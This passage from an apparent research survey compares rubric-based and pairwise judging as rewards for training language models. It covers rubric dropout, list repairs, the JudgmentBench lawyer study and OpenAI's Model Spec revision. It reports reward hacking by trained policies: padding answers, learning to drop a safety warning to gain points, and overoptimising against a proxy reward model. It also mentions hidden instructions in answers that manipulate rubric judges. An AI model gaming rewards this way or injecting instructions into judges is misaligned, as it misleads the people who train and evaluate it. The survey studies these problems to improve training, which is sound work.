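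| Share of criteria omitted | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, with half the criteria omitted, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, omitting 60% of the criteria lowered the score late in training to 27.7, perhaps because too few criteria were left.

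Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted only 12.5% of the time. A variant that omits similar criteria as a group raised the late scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

The medical gains may be mostly noise. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, using a 4-billion-parameter model and omitting half the criteria individually. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the model trained without omitting criteria. The gain of up to 7 points in science is more convincing.

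### Do judges without the list see an improvement?

Training on a repaired list should produce answers that look better to someone who has never seen the list. Five of the seven methods have results that test this fairly directly. The table compares training on unrepaired lists with training on repaired ones.

| Method | Test | Unrepaired | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 56.5 |
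| *Chasing the Tail* | Wins on medical questions | 21.7 | 34.4 |
| RubricArmor, 7 billion parameters | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| SibylSense | Wins on medical questions | 49.6 | 60.6 |
| MetaRubric, 8 billion parameters | PubMedQA, correct answers | 70.0 | 76.8 |

All five improved, but the two largest gains were measured least independently. GPT-4.1 wrote the lists for *Chasing the Tail* and also chose the winners. The judge for SibylSense used the experts' answers as the gold standard, so it may have rewarded the same superficial features that the memory had picked up.

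PubMedQA has an answer key, which avoids this problem. But MetaRubric's training lists for PubMedQA included a criterion for the correct answer, so the test is close to what the model trained on. Another training algorithm, DAPO, reached 76.6 without the repairs.

Language models did the rating in the other four rows, so people might disagree with the ratings. The evidence that the repairs in DR Tulu and Rubric Dropout helped comes from benchmarks that mostly use their own lists of criteria for grading.

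### What repairs miss and what they cost

OnlineRubrics instructs o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, so, like criteria drawn from human preferences, the new criteria can't cover what both answers omit. RubricArmor's attacker can invent faults that no policy has shown yet, but the same model attacks, judges quality and repairs the list, so anything it gets wrong is likely to go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the list. DR Tulu's searches help with published facts, but not with a judge's poor sense of what matters.

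New criteria can also conflict with old ones. Suppose the judge classifies the signs of internal bleeding as "background that the user doesn't need". An answer that meets the four original criteria then scores 14/17. Leaving out the signs loses 2 points but gains 3, for a score of 15/17, so the repair would train the policy to omit a safety warning.

OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to general lists that average 10.4, so the judge has to give nearly 80% more verdicts. It also makes eight comparisons per prompt over three passes through 1,500 prompts, which comes to 36,000 calls to o3-mini. RubricArmor and *Chasing the Tail* repair their lists once, before training, and can then reuse them. Rubric Dropout needs no extra judging, and its grouped variant only has to sort the criteria once.

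Changing the list also makes the training reward harder to interpret. The padded warfarin answer's score fell from 1 to 0.82 although the answer stayed the same, so a policy's average reward could fall while its answers improved. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward were not necessarily the best on benchmarks, although the two usually rose together within a run. Trainers therefore need a separate, fixed test. Rezaei and colleagues tested their models against human-written lists without any of the added criteria. On their general prompts, the score was 61.0 after training with the original lists and 63.2 after training with OnlineRubrics.

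## When is it better to judge without a list?

Repairing a list only works if somebody can put the missing quality into words. Experts can often recognise good work without being able to explain what makes it good, and in such cases it may be better to compare whole answers. Most of the evidence for this comes from people ranking finished answers, though, so it is less informative about training. Judges without a list also tend to prefer longer answers, and a policy could learn to exploit that preference.

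### Lawyers with and without a list

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged legal work both with and without a list of criteria. The 30 tasks are typical of large US law firms, such as making an indemnification clause more favourable to a client or drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria deduct points for faults such as invented content.

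The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write all the answers, aiming for intermediate, good or excellent work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. This gave them an intended ranking of the answers that didn't depend on either method of judging.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one at each level, and either scored all three on the rubric or picked the better answer in each pair, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

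| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The pairwise choices recovered the intended order almost perfectly, in less than half the time. But the gap in the second row is much smaller than in the first.

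### Why the two measures differ

The rank correlation pools the judgments of many lawyers, while the second measure treats each comparison separately. For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise choices. They then compared each resulting order with the intended one. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed.

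Pooling cancels out random mistakes. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently picks the right answer with probability 0.669, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k}\approx 0.93$$

Individual lawyers were wrong a third of the time, but their pooled choices put two levels in the right order 91% of the time.

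Pooling scores can't correct an error that the rubric causes in all of them. The pooled rubric scores put two levels in the right order only 57% of the time, hardly better than a single comparison. Both answers got the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. When the points differed, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one.

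The smaller gap is more relevant to training, where a reward often depends on a single judgment. Getting the larger benefit would require many independent judgments of each pair.

### What the lawyers may have been responding to

In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent answer but replaced the weaker one with a new answer at the same lower level, written to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

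Suppose length helped the excellent answer before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

This gives $L\approx0.133$ and $Q\approx0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' advantage over chance. With equal lengths, they would win about 57% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

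The lawyers with the most experience matched the intended order least often. Those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7% of their pairwise choices, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. These groups contain only seven and three lawyers, respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also look for something the prompts didn't vary.

The study also tested only one set of rubrics. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. Shen and colleagues showed that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how the list is written, so other rubrics might do much better.

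Eight language models also matched the intended order more often in pairs than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 89.0% of pairwise comparisons and 46.5% of rubric comparisons. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% and 42.7%, so its rubric scores did worse than guessing. The cause was mainly the deductions:

| Intended level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
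| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Excellent answers outscored intermediate ones on 37% of tasks when the deductions were counted and on 83% when they were ignored. However, if the deductions were correct, the "excellent" answers contained more faults, and their lower scores may have been justified.

### Checklists in human examinations

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Yang and colleagues cite later research on school essays in which comparing essays was more reliable than marking them with a rubric and took less mental effort. They also cite evidence that comparisons pick up qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness. But graders using either method can agree closely while responding to the wrong thing, such as length.

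Checklists have a similar problem in medical exams. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges and colleagues had 14 each of medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interview actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores, probably because they asked fewer routine questions. The two scores also measured partly different things, since the checklist covered the content of the interview and the overall rating covered how the doctor conducted it.

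Overall grades on law exams can be unreliable. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. Rubrics make graders agree more, especially when the rubrics are specific to the task and the graders have examples or training.

Nagl also reports a result that goes against JudgmentBench. On 205 student answers from four US law-school exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used a condensed version of the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without the rubric. Using the rubric to compare answers in pairs brought no further improvement.

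Nagl's explanation is that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics capture this well. The prompts in JudgmentBench instead raised or lowered all six qualities together. Yang and colleagues tested this objection by generating answers with mixed levels, such as excellent precision with intermediate depth. GPT-5.4 still did better when it compared answers in pairs, at 58% against 45%. This weakens the objection, but no lawyers judged the mixed answers, and the differences between answers still came from prompting a model.

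### What a trainer loses without a list

Judges that compare whole answers can favour one because of its position in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders mostly corrects this, but it doubles the number of judgments. A bias towards longer answers is harder to correct. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that yes-or-no criteria avoid direct comparisons and numerical scales, which cause many of the known problems with judges. These criteria don't prevent padding, though, as the long medical answers from models trained on lists showed.

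Replacing the judge with a reward model trained on preferences doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller ones on its choices. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the policy's score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. Policies trained with rubrics showed the same pattern when a stronger judge graded them.

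Comparisons can also fail to produce a useful reward. *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, first scored each criterion separately. About half the scores were close to the maximum, so the reward hardly distinguished good reports from bad ones. *QUEST* then compared each report with one from a stronger model. The model being trained lost nearly every time, so almost all the rewards were 0. *QUEST* eventually adopted a different pairwise scoring method.

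Comparing a policy's own answers with one another avoids that problem. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 verdicts, whereas checking each answer against 20 criteria takes 160. But the judge must read two answers for each comparison, and the result is only a ranking, so if all eight answers omit the same safety warning, one of them still ranks first.

A bare preference also comes without reasons that anyone can check. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade and requires examiners to reconsider it if a candidate makes substantiated objections. Nagl argues that "this script is better than that one" doesn't meet this standard, and a script's rank can change when the other scripts change. People who train models need reasons too, and Meta's fix for self-praising answers depended on having a list of criteria to edit.

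Judges that use a list can still be manipulated. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based judges in 56.9% of attacks on average. In another study, pairwise judging resisted adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring did.

### Combining a list with an overall judgment

A judge can read the list and then give its own overall score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, and it did as well as ProRubric in the medical experiment described earlier. In the US law exams, having GPT-5 score every element of the rubric separately was no better than asking it for one grade. The judge can also consider a serious fault that isn't on the list, although nobody can then trace exactly how it reached the score.

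Another option is to compare two answers on one criterion at a time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) starts with explicit general principles. For each pair, a model turns these into criteria based on how the two answers differ. A judge then compares the answers on each criterion, and a separate step combines the results.

This could separate answers that a yes-or-no checklist treats as equal. Suppose two answers to the warfarin question both warn about bleeding, one in the first sentence and the other after 500 words of history. Both get the full 5 points on a checklist. A judge that compares how clearly they give the warning can prefer the first answer and give a reason that others can check. This seems promising because the criteria in JudgmentBench often produced ties. But Nagl notes that comparisons with fixed reference scripts and a reason for each criterion are still untested for law exams.

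### General principles instead of detailed rules

A trainer can also keep written standards but make them broader. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

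OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A rule such as "keep answers short" would suit some users and annoy others. But OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries and some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and still a set of rules for action, but objects that some of the deleted guidance, such as "love humanity", was more than stylistic. The revised Spec warns models against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. A judge that applies broad principles faces the same difficulty, because it has to fill in what they leave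 open.

The revision doesn't show that general principles make a better reward. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and it hasn't yet shared results from the new training methods it is exploring.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained models using feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned from it to avoid several kinds of harmful behaviour, including expressing a desire for power, but more detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms.

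In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, task-specific criteria did better than general ones on questions that need expert knowledge. Studies of grading help explain why. Nagl reports that when open models graded German criminal-law answers without a solution or rubric, their grades barely correlated with human grades. On another set of German legal cases, a judge given ten general criteria and a reference solution reached a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders.

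General criteria can work if the judge gets the details of the task from somewhere else, such as the photographs in virtual try-on. But more material doesn't always help. A grading scheme and sample solution improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders on German law exams but reduced GPT-5.1's.

### Matching the method to the task

Researchers already use different methods for different tasks. *EvoRS* (2026) lists pairwise judging for creative writing and role-play, and checking individual claims for answers based on sources. Many tasks need a combination. A legal memo, for example, has stated requirements, depends partly on qualities that lawyers find hard to describe, and may need a record of reasons. A trainer could check the stated requirements first and then compare only the answers that meet them.

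| Feature of the task | Form of judging the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states its requirements | A checklist written for that prompt | Fairly strong: checklist training beat reward models on tests of following instructions |
| A validator can settle each criterion | The validator's verdicts, with a critic choosing what to check if checks are expensive | Good for facts and code, but largely untested for advice |
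| Experts recognise quality but can't fully describe it | Pairwise comparison of answers of similar length, pooled over several judgments | Moderate for ranking answers, weak for training |
| People need to audit or dispute the verdict | A task-specific rubric with a reason for each criterion | Based more on legal duties and ease of correction than on experiments |
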